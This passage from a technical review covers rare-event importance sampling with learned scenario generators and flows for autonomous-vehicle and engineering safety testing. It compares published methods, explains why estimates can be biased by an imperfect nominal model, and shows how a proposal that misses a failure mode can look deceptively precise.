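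To guard against this, one could generate a fixed share of the samples with the known nominal steps and use the density of the whole mixture to compute every path's weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a defensive mixture to bound every weight. If 10% of the samples are nominal, no weight exceeds 10, and the error is at worst about that of plain Monte Carlo with a tenth of the runs.

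For the truck, even this would require more simulation than the study could run. At a failure rate of 3%, a weighted estimate with a 10% relative error needs at least 3,200 runs, no matter how well the model covers the failures, and these would take 42 hours at 47 seconds per run.

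## Scenario generators trained on recorded data

In most of the tests so far, the nominal distribution was a formula that the engineer chose, such as Gaussian sensor noise. No formula describes how people drive, so engineers train generative models on recorded traffic. Such a scenario generator can serve as the nominal distribution, in which case it should produce each traffic situation as often as it occurs on real roads. The engineer can also steer the generator towards dangerous situations and use it as the proposal.

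Importance weights correct for the steering, but they leave errors in the nominal model untouched. Let $\hat p$ be the learned model of the nominal distribution $p$, and $q$ the steered generator. Since $p$ is unknown, each failure gets the weight $\hat p/q$, and the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,\frac{\hat p(x)}{q(x)}\right] = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,\hat p(x)\,dx = P + \int \mathbb{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,\big(\hat p(x)-p(x)\big)\,dx.$$

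The right-hand side does not depend on the proposal $q$. A bad proposal makes the estimate noisier. Running more simulations reduces this noise but does not change the last term.

The usual tests of a generative model hardly detect this error. Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million, and the model assigns 0.1% of its probability to invented situations in which cars collide. The estimate is then about a thousand times too high, but the average log-density of recorded traffic falls by only 0.001. A model that leaves out crashes scores no worse on recordings that contain no crashes. The 40-fold gap that de Gelder and colleagues found between two models of the same motorway cut-ins was an error of this kind, as was part of the bias in latent-space importance sampling.

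### A flow trained on dangerous encounters

*Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trains two flows, one for $\hat p$ and one for the generator $q$. Each scenario is four numbers that give the starting position and velocity of a cyclist at a simulated junction. The first flow learns $\hat p$ from inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections. The second also receives the route of an approaching car and learns to place the cyclist where it will come close to the car.

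The generator learns by maximizing a weighted average of $\log q(x)$ over sampled scenarios. The weight is

$$w(x) = r(x) + \beta\,\hat p(x), \qquad r(x) = e^{-(\text{smallest distance between car and cyclist})}.$$

The cross-entropy method also maximizes a weighted log-density, but its weights make the failure distribution the target. If the training samples come from a fixed distribution $\pi$, the weight that Ding and colleagues use makes the target proportional to $\pi(x)\,(r(x)+\beta\,\hat p(x))$. Because the two terms are added, dangerous encounters that never happen on real roads keep some weight, and so do common harmless ones.

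To collect training samples, an adaptive sampler moves each scenario toward higher values of the score $r(x) - \gamma_s\,q(x)$, where the constant $\gamma_s$ weights the second term. It estimates the slope from small random changes to the scenario, so it needs no derivatives of the simulator. Once the generator has learned a failure mode, $q$ is high there, which lowers the score, and the sampler moves elsewhere. In a toy problem with four modes, this sampler found all of them, while a sampler that followed $r$ alone got stuck.

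The table gives the approximate number of simulations used for training and the share of generated scenarios that ended in a collision.

| Method | Training simulations | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random cyclists | none | 9% |
| Hand-written rules | none | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning, one Gaussian | 1,000 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning, Gaussian mixture | 1,000 | 98% |
| Flow with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 100% |
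| Flow with the adaptive sampler | 3,000 | 100% |
| Flow with uniform sampling | 100,000 | 100% |

The collision rate is again a poor measure of coverage. The flow with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 100% but found only one failure mode, and the Gaussian mixture put nearly all its weight on a single component. Collisions were also common in this test. Uniformly random cyclists would have produced about 270 in 3,000 simulations.

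Both flows have exact densities, so Ding and colleagues could have computed $\hat p/q$ for every sample and estimated how often cyclists like those in the recordings would be hit. Instead, they used the generated scenarios to compare driving agents. They trained two versions of each of six reinforcement-learning agents, one with uniformly placed cyclists and one with generated cyclists, and tested both. The agents looked almost equally safe with uniformly placed cyclists but differed clearly with generated ones. One agent, which learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, avoided most collisions even when it had not trained on the generated scenarios. Training on them helped DDPG, DQN and SAC a little but did not help PPO or A2C.

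This ranking shows how the agents cope with one set of difficult encounters. Ding and colleagues trained the generator against a simple car-following model, so it may miss encounters that only a particular agent handles badly. For the test, they reduced the standard deviation of the generator's input noise to 0.2. This put an ordinary noise value of 1 five standard deviations from the mean, so the generator almost never produced many of the encounters it had learned. They caution that their conclusions may hold only for this junction.

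### Steering a traffic model as it generates

Many recent generators learn only from ordinary traffic, and the user steers them toward dangerous scenarios during sampling, which is called test-time guidance. In a diffusion model, the user defines a loss that falls as two vehicles approach each other, and the sampler adjusts the sample after each denoising step to lower that loss. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) applies such a loss to vehicles within 80 metres of each other. It also generates 20 candidate paths each time it replans and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

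*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the many denoising steps with a single pass through a network that turns Gaussian noise into 5.2 seconds of accelerations and turning rates for every vehicle. The method then selects the vehicles closest to a collision and adjusts their actions in 30 optimization steps. The loss is the sum of the distances from each selected vehicle to the nearest unselected one, plus a penalty for leaving the road. The simulator executes the first half second, and the process repeats.

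They trained on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, and tested on 100 scenes. The realism score runs from 0 to 1 and combines four measures: time spent off the road, the average and final distances from the recorded paths, and how far accelerations and jerks differ from those of human drivers. They also report collisions as a score. The raw rates they give for RiskFlow show that a score of 0 means collisions in 34% of scenes and a score of 1 means 56%, so the table converts the scores back to collision rates. The table covers the test with five controlled vehicles.

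| Generator | Scenes with a collision | Realism | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 53% | 0.32 | not reported |
| BITS | 39% | 0.57 | not reported |
| CTG (diffusion) | 42% | 0.64 | 1.7 minutes |
| CTG++ (diffusion) | 44% | 0.62 | 18.2 minutes |
| CCDiff (diffusion, 2025) | 46% | 0.54 | 3.8 minutes |
| RiskFlow | 46% | 0.74 | 0.8 minutes |

RiskFlow matches CCDiff's collision rate, scores higher on realism and is nearly five times as fast. Its lead in realism is smaller when the simulator executes more of each plan before replanning, and with three to five seconds between plans, CTG++ scores as high or higher on realism.

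But the guidance causes few of the collisions. Without guidance, RiskFlow's network produced a collision in 49% of scenes, and a comparable diffusion model did so in 48%. The penalty for leaving the road lowered RiskFlow's rate to 44%, and then adding the collision-seeking term raised it to 46%. In the diffusion model, the collision-seeking term alone lowered the rate to 33%. These figures include collisions between any two vehicles. Real traffic has almost no collisions in such short scenes, so the unguided models would be useless as nominal distributions, even though they were trained on it.

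The realism score can't replace a probability either. Two of its four parts measure distance from the recorded path, so a crash loses points because the recorded drivers avoided it, even if real drivers could easily have had it. An engineer can't tell from a high score how often such a crash happens.

Li and colleagues report no densities or importance weights, and these would be hard to add. RiskFlow is deterministic after it draws the initial noise, so the density of the final actions depends on how the network and all 30 optimization steps together stretch space. Different noise samples may also lead to the same actions.

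Guided diffusion is easier to weight if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, because the guidance then only shifts the mean of each Gaussian step. The path weights from the previous section then apply, with the unguided model as $\hat p$. CrashDiffuser complicates the weighting by choosing the candidate with the lowest loss out of 20. If $G(x)$ is the probability that a new candidate has a higher loss than path $x$, this selection multiplies the density of $x$ by $20\,G(x)^{19}$. For a path with the median loss, the factor is about 1/26,000, and CrashDiffuser repeats the selection at every replanning step.

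### DiffTilt: a target with an explicit formula

Khandait and colleagues also steer a diffusion model with gradients, but DiffTilt's target distribution has a simple formula. The model learns pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input signal, such as a car's throttle and brake over time, and $y$ is the resulting behaviour, such as its speed. Another network learns a score $S(x,y)$ that is high for pairs close to failure. Exponential tilting multiplies the density of each pair by a power of $e$:

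$$q_\beta(x,y) = \frac{\hat p(x,y)\,e^{\beta S(x,y)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{\beta S(x,y)}\big].$$

Among all distributions with at least the same average score, this one has the smallest KL divergence from $\hat p$, so it changes the model as little as possible. Tilting raises the share of failures exactly when $e^{\beta S}$ is larger on average for failures than for other pairs. If every failure scores at least $m$ higher than every harmless pair, the share of failures is at least

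$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\hat P}{\hat P}\,e^{-\beta m}},$$

where $\hat P$ is the failure probability under the model. For $\hat P = 10^{-6}$, a value of $\beta m = 14$ is enough to make more than half of the samples failures. A learned score will rarely separate failures so cleanly.

The link to importance sampling follows from the ratio $\hat p/q_\beta = Z(\beta)\,e^{-\beta S}$. The diffusion density cancels, so the model's failure probability is

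$$\hat P = Z(\beta)\;\mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\text{failure}\}\,e^{-\beta S(x,y)}\big].$$

This formula is exact for samples from $q_\beta$, but the algorithm doesn't quite sample from $q_\beta$. Gradient guidance only approximates the tilted distribution, and the algorithm then picks one of several guided candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\beta S}$, which tilts the samples a second time. Khandait and colleagues don't estimate $Z(\beta)$ or any failure probability.

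None of this matters for finding failures, and neither does an unfaithful model, because the real simulator checks every candidate by computing the true behaviour from the input $x$ alone.

When estimating a failure probability, the simulator can correct the behaviour that follows from an input, but not how often the model generates that input. DiffTilt's model learned from randomly sampled inputs, so its frequencies reflect the sampling procedure rather than how often a real driver would apply the same throttle and brake inputs.

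Khandait and colleagues compared DiffTilt with FReaK, which fits a linear approximation to the system and optimizes the input. The table shows how many of the ten searches for each requirement succeeded. DiffTilt's model was trained on 4,000 pairs, and each search began with 16 unguided samples.

| Benchmark | Requirements or layouts | DiffTilt | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 10 | 69 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
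| Five cars in a row | 6 | 51 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Tractor with trailer | 6 | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |

DiffTilt never found a failure for three of the transmission requirements. Two of these concern gear changes, where many different inputs get the same score, so the gradient gives no direction. On the tractor, "failure" means reaching a parking position, and DiffTilt used a detailed measure of progress that FReaK can't use.

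DiffTilt's best result with the five cars was on a requirement that all of them keep their distance, where it needed 18 simulations on average and FReaK needed 110. These counts leave out DiffTilt's 4,000 training pairs. If each pair took one simulation, DiffTilt would have to run about 40 such searches for its total to be as low as FReaK's. The same model works for every requirement of a system, which makes that many searches more realistic. With only 500 training pairs, DiffTilt succeeded in 18 of the 60 tractor searches.

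### Learning from a handful of recorded failures

DiffTilt can create as many training examples as it needs, but after a real accident, engineers may have only minutes of data. *Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows* (Dawson, Li et al., 2025) presents CALNF, a method for this situation. CALNF infers the hidden conditions behind a failure, such as a shortage of aircraft, from recorded data such as flight delays.

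A flexible flow trained on four examples tends to memorize them. The usual remedy is to train a flow on ordinary data and penalize the failure model's distance from it, but the right strength of the penalty is hard to guess. CALNF instead draws five random subsets of the failure data, with replacement, and trains one flow on all of them and on the ordinary data. The flow takes as input a label that identifies the subset, or zeros for ordinary data. Training also searches for the label with which the flow best fits all the failure data. If the flow changes at most $L$ times as fast as its label, the learned failure distribution stays within a distance $L\|c^*\|$ of the ordinary one, where $c^*$ is the label found.

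The table shows a lower bound on the log-probability of failure data that the flow was not trained on, averaged over four random seeds. Higher values are better. Dawson and colleagues scaled the seismic and airline scores by a factor of 1,000.

| Problem | Ordinary data | Failure data | CALNF | Ensemble of flows | Best penalized flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem in the plane | 1,000 points | 20 points | −0.90 ± 0.10 | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −1.04 ± 0.06 |
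| Seismic imaging | 100 samples | 4 samples | 46.4 ± 0.3 | 46.1 ± 0.4 | 44.7 ± 0.4 |
| Drone with disabled controls | 2,235 points | 58 points | 7.55 ± 0.60 | 6.65 ± 0.98 | 3.26 ± 1.54 |
| Airline network | 9 days | 4 days | −2.11 ± 0.13 | −2.23 ± 0.06 | −2.23 ± 0.09 |

CALNF clearly beats the penalized flows on the drone problem, where all the failure data came from one flight, but its lead over the ensemble is small compared with the spread between random seeds. On the toy problem, the ensemble scored slightly higher than CALNF, although Dawson and colleagues write that CALNF did best on every problem.

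The airline data come from Southwest's breakdown in December 2022, when the company cancelled more than 16,000 flights and stranded over 2 million passengers. Dawson and colleagues combined CALNF with a queuing model of the busiest airports to study the first four days. Departures took longer to handle in Denver, Chicago and Dallas, which had severe cold, but not in Las Vegas. From the second day on, they inferred a growing shortage of aircraft in Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix. Nearly half of the aircraft bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix pass through Denver or Chicago, which could explain how the disruption spread to cities with good weather. Aircraft positions are not public, so outsiders can't check the inferred shortage directly.

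CALNF does not estimate how likely such a breakdown is, which Dawson and colleagues list as a limitation. One could compute importance weights from the flow, since it provides densities for both ordinary and disrupted conditions. But the ordinary density is based on nine days in December, which give almost no information about how often such a storm occurs. Estimating the failure rate by counting failures doesn't help much either, because there is only one. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, a single failure in a known period gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.025 to 5.6 times the observed rate.

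*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a traffic generator that retrieves recorded crashes suited to the current scene and uses them to steer the simulated vehicles. This should make the generated crashes more like real ones. To estimate how often such crashes happen, an engineer also needs to know how much driving took place without a crash.

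### Crash rates compared with the record

*TeraSim* (2025) points out that hand-written test scenarios can't give a reliable crash rate because they don't follow the distribution of real traffic. Learned generators don't necessarily solve this problem. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) guides a single diffusion model towards collisions to generate dangerous scenes and away from them to generate natural ones. The crash rate in the "natural" traffic therefore depends on how strong the user makes the guidance.

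*Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) reports a vehicle collision rate of 0.31% for its unguided model on nuScenes, slightly lower than the 0.36% for STRIVE without its adversarial search. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) puts the crash rate of human drivers at about one per million miles. At that rate, a person would have to drive about 3,100 miles to reach a 0.31% chance of a crash. If the 0.31% is the chance per vehicle in a short scene, the simulated vehicles still crash thousands of times as often as human drivers do.

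Yan and colleagues built a learned traffic model, NeuralNDE, whose crash rate matches the recorded one. It simulates a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors track every vehicle. A transformer network predicts the next movements of all vehicles together. Its training data contain so few crashes that on its own it produces far too many. When the predicted movements would lead to a conflict, a second network changes them to keep the vehicles apart. With a certain probability, however, the simulator leaves the dangerous movement uncorrected.

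In about 15,000 simulated hours, the model produced $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ crashes per kilometre, compared with $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$ in the records. This match is largely due to fitting, because Yan and colleagues adjusted the probability of allowing dangerous movements until the crash rate and crash types agreed with the records. The model also reproduces how closely vehicles pass each other in near misses, which is better evidence because they don't name near misses among the statistics they fitted.

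Importance weights were unnecessary because crashes at this roundabout are about 200 times as frequent per mile as the average for human drivers. At the average rate, collecting as many crashes in similar traffic would take about 3 million simulated hours.

The Michigan test of Autoware.Universe does use importance weights, and its nominal traffic is also fitted to crash records. Liu and colleagues let each simulated driver occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then scale the probabilities of different human errors by factors $I_i$ that minimize

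$$\sum_k \Big|\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i - R_k\Big|,$$

where $R_k$ is the recorded frequency of crash type $k$ and $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of error $i$ to it. Each factor must lie between 0.5 and 2, and they repeat the simulation and the fit until the frequencies settle. In an earlier version, they report that the resulting traffic has realistic crash rates and crash types.

This checks how often simulated human drivers crash into each other. The weighted estimate is for Autoware driving among them, and there is no recorded rate to compare it with. Yan and colleagues also point out that people may drive differently near an autonomous car.

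*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* tests two driving agents on a simulated highway, using a traffic model $\hat p$ based on recorded driving. It compares weighted crash rates from runs where the traffic is steered toward crashes with unweighted rates from runs without steering. The weighted estimates were as accurate as the unweighted ones and needed orders of magnitude less simulation, which is good evidence that the weights correct for the steering. But both estimates use the same $\hat p$, so any error in it affects them equally and the comparison can't reveal it.

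No published study seems to have both estimated a crash rate from a learned traffic model with importance weights and compared it with the recorded rate for the same vehicles on the same roads. The roundabout would be a good place to try this, because researchers can check the weights there against plain simulation and the traffic model against police reports.

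## Why training a proposal is unstable, and what steadies it

A proposal learns from failing runs, but it produces almost none before it is trained. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer call this a chicken-and-egg problem, and Lorek and colleagues call it a cold start. In the two-disk test, the failure probability is $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$, so about one in 530 batches of 400 nominal inputs contains a failure. Every method therefore starts with an easier target that near misses can satisfy, and much of the instability comes from how that target changes during training.

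### A hard boundary gives no direction

If the target is the failure distribution itself, a single sample that does not fail makes the reverse KL loss undefined. If every sample fails, the target density at each one is the nominal density times the same constant. The loss then has the same gradient as a loss for fitting the nominal distribution, so the update pushes the samples back towards ordinary inputs. Gao and colleagues describe both problems in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*.

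They therefore soften the boundary. An input that misses the threshold by $m$ has its nominal density multiplied by $e^{-\tau m}$. If $\tau$ is too low, the target peaks in the wrong place. In the two-disk test, the failure region starts 4.4 units from the origin, but with $\tau = 1$ the softened target peaks at 3.6, among harmless inputs. The peak reaches the edge of the failure region only when $\tau$ is about 2.2. If $\tau is very high, one distant sample can outweigh the rest of the batch, as with the hard boundary.

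Gao and colleagues found that training was robust for $\tau$ between 10 and 200 on the amplifier, charge pump and optical splitter. Using the best $\tau$ for each model lowered the average error, measured in powers of ten, from 0.07 to 0.026 for the amplifier, from 0.12 to 0.054 for the charge pump, and from 0.11 to 0.023 for the optical splitter. But they could identify the best $\tau$ only because they knew the right answer. The useful range also depends on the units of the performance function, since $\tau$ multiplies it.

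Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer soften the boundary for a different reason, which is to let harmless runs replace stored ones so that the stored set can move gradually towards failure. A hard boundary would prevent those replacements. They report good results for any softening scale between 0.0001 and 0.01. Scales this small leave the boundary sharp, but their training can use it because it only compares how close two runs came to failure and doesn't need a gradient.

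### Forward or reverse KL divergence

Gao and colleagues train with the reverse KL divergence and report that the forward KL divergence performed significantly worse. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer chose the forward KL divergence. Both choices make sense, because the trouble that Gao and colleagues describe comes from how they estimated the forward divergence. They drew samples from the proposal itself and minimized

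$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i)\log r(x_i), \qquad r(x) = \frac{\text{target density at } x}{q(x)}.$$

If the proposal moves to a region where the target is almost zero, $r$ and $r \log r$ are both close to zero at every sample. The estimated loss is then close to zero, as it would be for a perfect fit, even though the true divergence is very large. Gao and colleagues give this explanation in an appendix but report no error figures for the experiment.

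The formula can even give a lower loss to a proposal that has lost a failure mode than to a perfect one. Suppose the target is the normalized failure distribution of the two-corner example, and the proposal has the same shape as the target in one corner but leaves out the other. Then $r = 1/2$ at every sample, and the estimated loss is $\tfrac12\log\tfrac12 \approx -0.35$, compared with 0 for a perfect proposal.

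The cross-entropy method avoids this problem by computing the weights first and holding them fixed while it updates the proposal. Moving the proposal away from the failing samples then increases the loss, as it should. But the loss can still be very noisy. If the logarithms of the weights have a standard deviation of 2, a batch of 100 samples carries about as much information as two equally weighted ones. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer point out that this noise grows rapidly with the number of inputs and is worst when the proposal is far from the target.

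The Markov chain limits the influence of any single run. Suppose one of 100 runs has a thousand times the weight of each of the others. It would carry 91% of the total weight in a weighted loss, but it fills only one of the 100 places in the stored set. The drawback is that new runs rarely replace a run with such a high weight, so the network may train on it for many rounds.

Minimizing the reverse KL divergence avoids such weights but usually requires derivatives from the simulator. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer treat the flight and driving simulators as black boxes that don't provide derivatives.

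Lorek and colleagues compared the two divergences under more equal conditions. They used each loss to refine the same starting Gaussian mixture, with samples drawn from that mixture. The forward KL divergence gave the smaller spread on three of the four problems with 2 to 10 inputs, and the reverse did so on all three with 40 to 100. The weights in the two losses may explain this pattern. In the reverse loss, each weight is the new mixture's density divided by the starting mixture's, so all the weights begin at 1. In the forward loss, they are uneven from the start, and more so with many inputs.

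Sinha and colleagues also train their flows on Markov-chain samples, and they found that minimizing the KL divergence was more stable than minimizing the Hellinger distance. The Hellinger distance would seem the more natural loss, because its square is $2-2G$, where $G$ is the overlap that determines the error of bridge sampling. The paper gives no figures, but a simple case suggests a reason. For two unit-variance Gaussians whose centres are 10 apart, the KL divergence is 50, and its slope with respect to the distance between the centres is 10. The squared Hellinger distance is almost at its maximum of 2, and its slope is about 0.00002, so training would get almost no signal from it until the distributions overlapped.

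### Settling on a few failure modes too early

Gabrié reports that even very flexible flows trained with the reverse KL divergence often cover only some of the target's modes, and describes annealing as a natural but heuristic remedy. Annealing starts with an easy target and changes it gradually, so the flow can find separate modes before the target becomes narrow.

Helal and Elvira give the most detailed advice on annealing. In FAMIS, five settings change during training:

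| Setting | Start | End | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary threshold | 5 | 0 | If it starts too low, the target is hard to reach. If it starts too high, training wastes effort on irrelevant inputs. |
| Sharpness of the smooth step | Small | 10 to 25 | If it is too high, the target is nearly discontinuous and training becomes unstable. |
| Temperature | 20 | 1 | If it starts near 1, the proposal may settle on some of the modes. If it starts too high, the first target is too unlike the last. |
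| Share of forward KL in the loss | 0.5 | 0.1 | If it is too low, the proposal may miss modes. If it is too high, the fit stays loose. |
| Share of samples from the broad Cauchy distribution | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.15 | If it is too low, training may miss modes. If it is too high, the updates are noisy and training is slow. |

A temperature of 20 flattens the target by raising its density to the power 1/20. For a standard Gaussian nominal distribution, the density at the centre of each disk in the two-disk test is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ times the density at the origin. At temperature 20, this ratio rises to about 0.49, so the nominal density does little to keep the proposal away from either disk.

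Helal and Elvira lower the temperature linearly and recommend reaching the final value of 1 after 85 to 90% of the training rounds. In a 700-round run that reaches 1 at 90%, the temperature is still about 3 at round 560. They warn against reaching 1 earlier, when the threshold is already near zero and the step is sharp, because the target then becomes narrow and steep-edged before the proposal covers all of it. They also recommend at least 1,000 rounds for a more stable result, although their own experiments used 700.

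### Starting from earlier weights

A good starting point reduces how much each round has to learn. Sinha and colleagues start each stage's flow from the weights of the previous one. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer first train their network to reproduce the nominal disturbances. NOFIS adds near-identity layers in each round, which serve the same purpose.

Earlier weights help less when the target changes a lot between stages. Sinha and colleagues tried lowering the total mass at each stage to 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 of its previous value. Their formula gives about 3 stages for the two corners with a factor of 0.01 and 18 with 0.5. Using fewer stages takes fewer simulations, but very small factors made the flows hard to train, so they chose 0.3.

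### Which remedies researchers have tested

An ablation compares a method with a version that lacks one of its parts. Few of these remedies have been through one. The clearest results are:

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance value as an input to the diffusion model | Rounds until training converged, two corners | 8.0 ± 2.0 | 4.0 ± 0.5 |
| Minimum width for every Gaussian in a mixture | Problems, out of seven, where at least 19 of 20 runs failed | 5 | 0 |
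| Four Gaussians in FAMIS instead of two | Error on a failure region with four separate parts | 49% | 2% |
| Flow added to a Gaussian mixture | Spread of the estimates, two disks | 0.72% | 0.39% |
| Flow added to a Gaussian mixture | Spread of the estimates, image network | 0.68% | 0.62% |

Delecki and colleagues obtained the diffusion result using five random seeds. Each round takes 10,000 simulations, so the version without the extra input would have exceeded the method's budget of 50,000. Coverage rose only from 0.80 to 0.84, less than the spread between seeds. They ran this ablation only on the two corners, so it doesn't show how much the extra input helps with the 1,200 numbers of the F-16 problem.

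Lorek and colleagues tested a minimum width for the Gaussians in a mixture. In their first stage, they repeatedly fit the mixture to the samples nearest failure without using weights, which can make the Gaussians collapse. To prevent this, they keep every covariance above half the nominal one. This limit can stop the mixture from reaching the real threshold, so they relax it when progress stalls and restore it at the end. They count a run as failed if its estimate is zero or not a finite number. They describe the 20 runs as evaluation runs, so the counts of failed runs may reflect one trained mixture per problem rather than 20 separate trainings.

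In the FAMIS test by Helal and Elvira, more simulations did not make up for too few Gaussians. With two Gaussians, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 inputs lowered the error only from 51% to 38%. An error near 50% would be expected if the proposal covered two of four equally likely parts. But extra Gaussians can increase the error when samples are scarce. On the region with four branches, with batches of 50, the error was 18% with four Gaussians and 8% with two.

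The last two rows of the table compare a neural network with a simple proposal. Lorek and colleagues tested their best Gaussian mixture against their best flow on seven problems, and the flow lowered the variance by a factor of 1.2 to 6.8. With only 20 runs per method, chance alone can easily produce a factor of up to 2.5. Only two problems, both with two inputs, had a larger factor than that. On the problems with 10 to 100 inputs, the factor was between 1.2 and 2.1.

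Gao and colleagues tested some of their design choices on three engineering models. They trained all the layers in every round instead of freezing the earlier ones, used nine thresholds instead of four to six, and lowered $\tau$ to 1. None of these changes consistently improved the estimates, and training all the layers needed more computation. They also write that NOFIS doesn't work properly if it trains directly on the final threshold or on the average loss over all thresholds, but they give no figures for either.

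The other remedies are supported only by recommendation or argument. Helal and Elvira present their five schedules as tuning advice and publish no comparison with others. Sinha and colleagues do not compare reused weights with a fresh start, and Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer do not test their network without its initial training on nominal disturbances. These steps may well be important, but the published results do not show how much each one contributes.

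### How much the results vary between runs

Simple proposals can be as unstable to train as neural ones. In the F-16 tests by Delecki and colleagues, the cross-entropy method's coverage varied so much across seeds that its standard deviation was larger than its mean, while the diffusion model's coverage hardly varied.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer found similar behaviour on their own F-16 problem. Over ten trials, the cross-entropy method's relative error had a standard deviation of 175 percentage points, compared with 10 for the state-dependent Gaussian. An estimate can't be more than 100% too low, so a spread this wide means that some estimates were several times too high. This happens when a sample has a very large weight.

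The neural proposal had a slightly higher standard deviation than the cross-entropy method at the crosswalk (13 percentage points against 11) and on the pendulum (6 against 5). Its advantage on these two systems was a smaller bias. For aircraft collision avoidance, its standard deviation was lower, at 27 percentage points against 50.

A small published spread doesn't prove that training was stable. Helal and Elvira also tested Neal's funnel, a distribution in which one input sets the spread of all the others. With 51 inputs, the true failure probability was $1.37 \times 10^{-5}$. The flow method REIN gave an average estimate of $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$, with a listed spread of 3.3%. If every run had come within a few percent of that average, each estimate would have been too low by a factor of 4.5. But REIN's listed logarithmic error corresponds to a typical factor of about 400, so the two figures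 can't both describe the variation between runs. The 3.3% may be an error computed within each run, which would not show how widely the answers differed between trainings. FAMIS had a spread of 7.4% and an average estimate within 1% of the true value.

### Costs that the comparisons leave out

Published simulation counts usually cover one finished run, including its training, but not the runs used to choose the settings. Sinha and colleagues considered four sizes for the steps between stages and four lengths for the Markov chains. If they varied one setting at a time and ran each version once on the two corners, their formula implies about 800,000 simulations, seven times as many as a single run needs. They avoided a similar search on the computationally demanding simulators by reusing most of these settings, but they had to make the flow smaller for the rockets because of the 100 inputs.

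Helal and Elvira tuned every method for each example. On the funnel with 101 inputs, FAMIS used 72,000 evaluations and subset simulation used 275,000. An engineer who tried four settings of FAMIS would use more evaluations than a single run of subset simulation, although subset simulation also has settings to tune. FAMIS would still be more precise, with a spread of 3.1% compared with 14.7%. Subset simulation would need about 23 times as many evaluations as it used to match that precision.

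Training the network can take longer than running the simulations. In Delecki and colleagues' experiments, the average times for five problems with five seeds each add up to about 193 hours for the diffusion models and 26 hours for the cross-entropy method, on a machine with one GPU. They write that a full search over the diffusion settings was infeasible. Trying ten settings on the F-16 alone, with five seeds each, would have taken 16 days.

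A flow that only refines an existing mixture takes much less computing time. Lorek and colleagues report about 40 seconds for this step on the image network. If the 1.2-fold reduction in variance is real, it saves roughly 19,000 evaluations when the final estimate uses 100,000. Leaving aside any evaluations needed to train the flow, the step saves time overall if one evaluation takes more than about 2 milliseconds, as it would on most driving simulators.

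Tuning is also harder on a real simulator because there is no known answer to compare with. An engineer who chooses the settings whose weighted samples vary least may pick the ones that made the proposal lose a failure mode.

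## Failures that the learned proposal never saw

A proposal that has lost a failure mode can look better than one that still covers it, because its weights vary less. In the two-corner example, suppose training has found only the right-hand corner, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both at least 3, and the engineer samples from a unit-variance Gaussian centred at $(3, 3)$. The left-hand corner, where $x_1 \le -3$ and $x_2 \ge 3$, accounts for the other half of the failure probability.

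### An estimate that settles on half the answer

Of 10,000 samples, about 2,500 fail. The estimate is about $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, with a relative error of about 4% as estimated from the spread of the weighted samples, but the true failure probability is $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$. A sample reaches the left-hand corner only if $x_1$ falls at least six standard deviations below its mean under the proposal while $x_2$ stays above its own mean, which has a probability of $4.9 \times 10^{-10}$. The chance that any of the 10,000 samples lands there is about 5 in a million.

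The estimator is nevertheless unbiased. A sample in the left-hand corner has an average weight of about 3,700, so a single one would raise the estimate to 0.37, which is 100,000 times the true value. If 200,000 engineers each ran this experiment, about one of them would report a failure probability near 0.37 and the rest would report half the true value. The average of all their reports would be about right, which is all that unbiasedness guarantees.

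The variance formula in the theory section gives a true relative error of about 49,000% for one such experiment, not 4%. Reducing it to 10% would take 240 billion runs, 9,000 times as many as plain Monte Carlo needs.

The rule of thumb that $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ runs are enough is misleading here too. The forward KL divergence is 11.7, which suggests about 120,000 runs. But 11.7 is the midpoint between the average of $\log(q^*/q)$ in the right-hand corner, 1.8, and its average in the left-hand corner, 21.5. The exact condition of Beh and colleagues requires the number of runs to be well above $q^*/q$ in both corners, so the engineer would need billions of runs.

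*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved a general result of this kind. In its theorem, a standard Gaussian variable causes a failure if it is at least $\gamma$ or at most $-k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and the proposal is a unit-variance Gaussian centred at $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. If the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate approaches the probability of the failures at or above $\gamma$ alone, and the error computed from the samples stays moderate.

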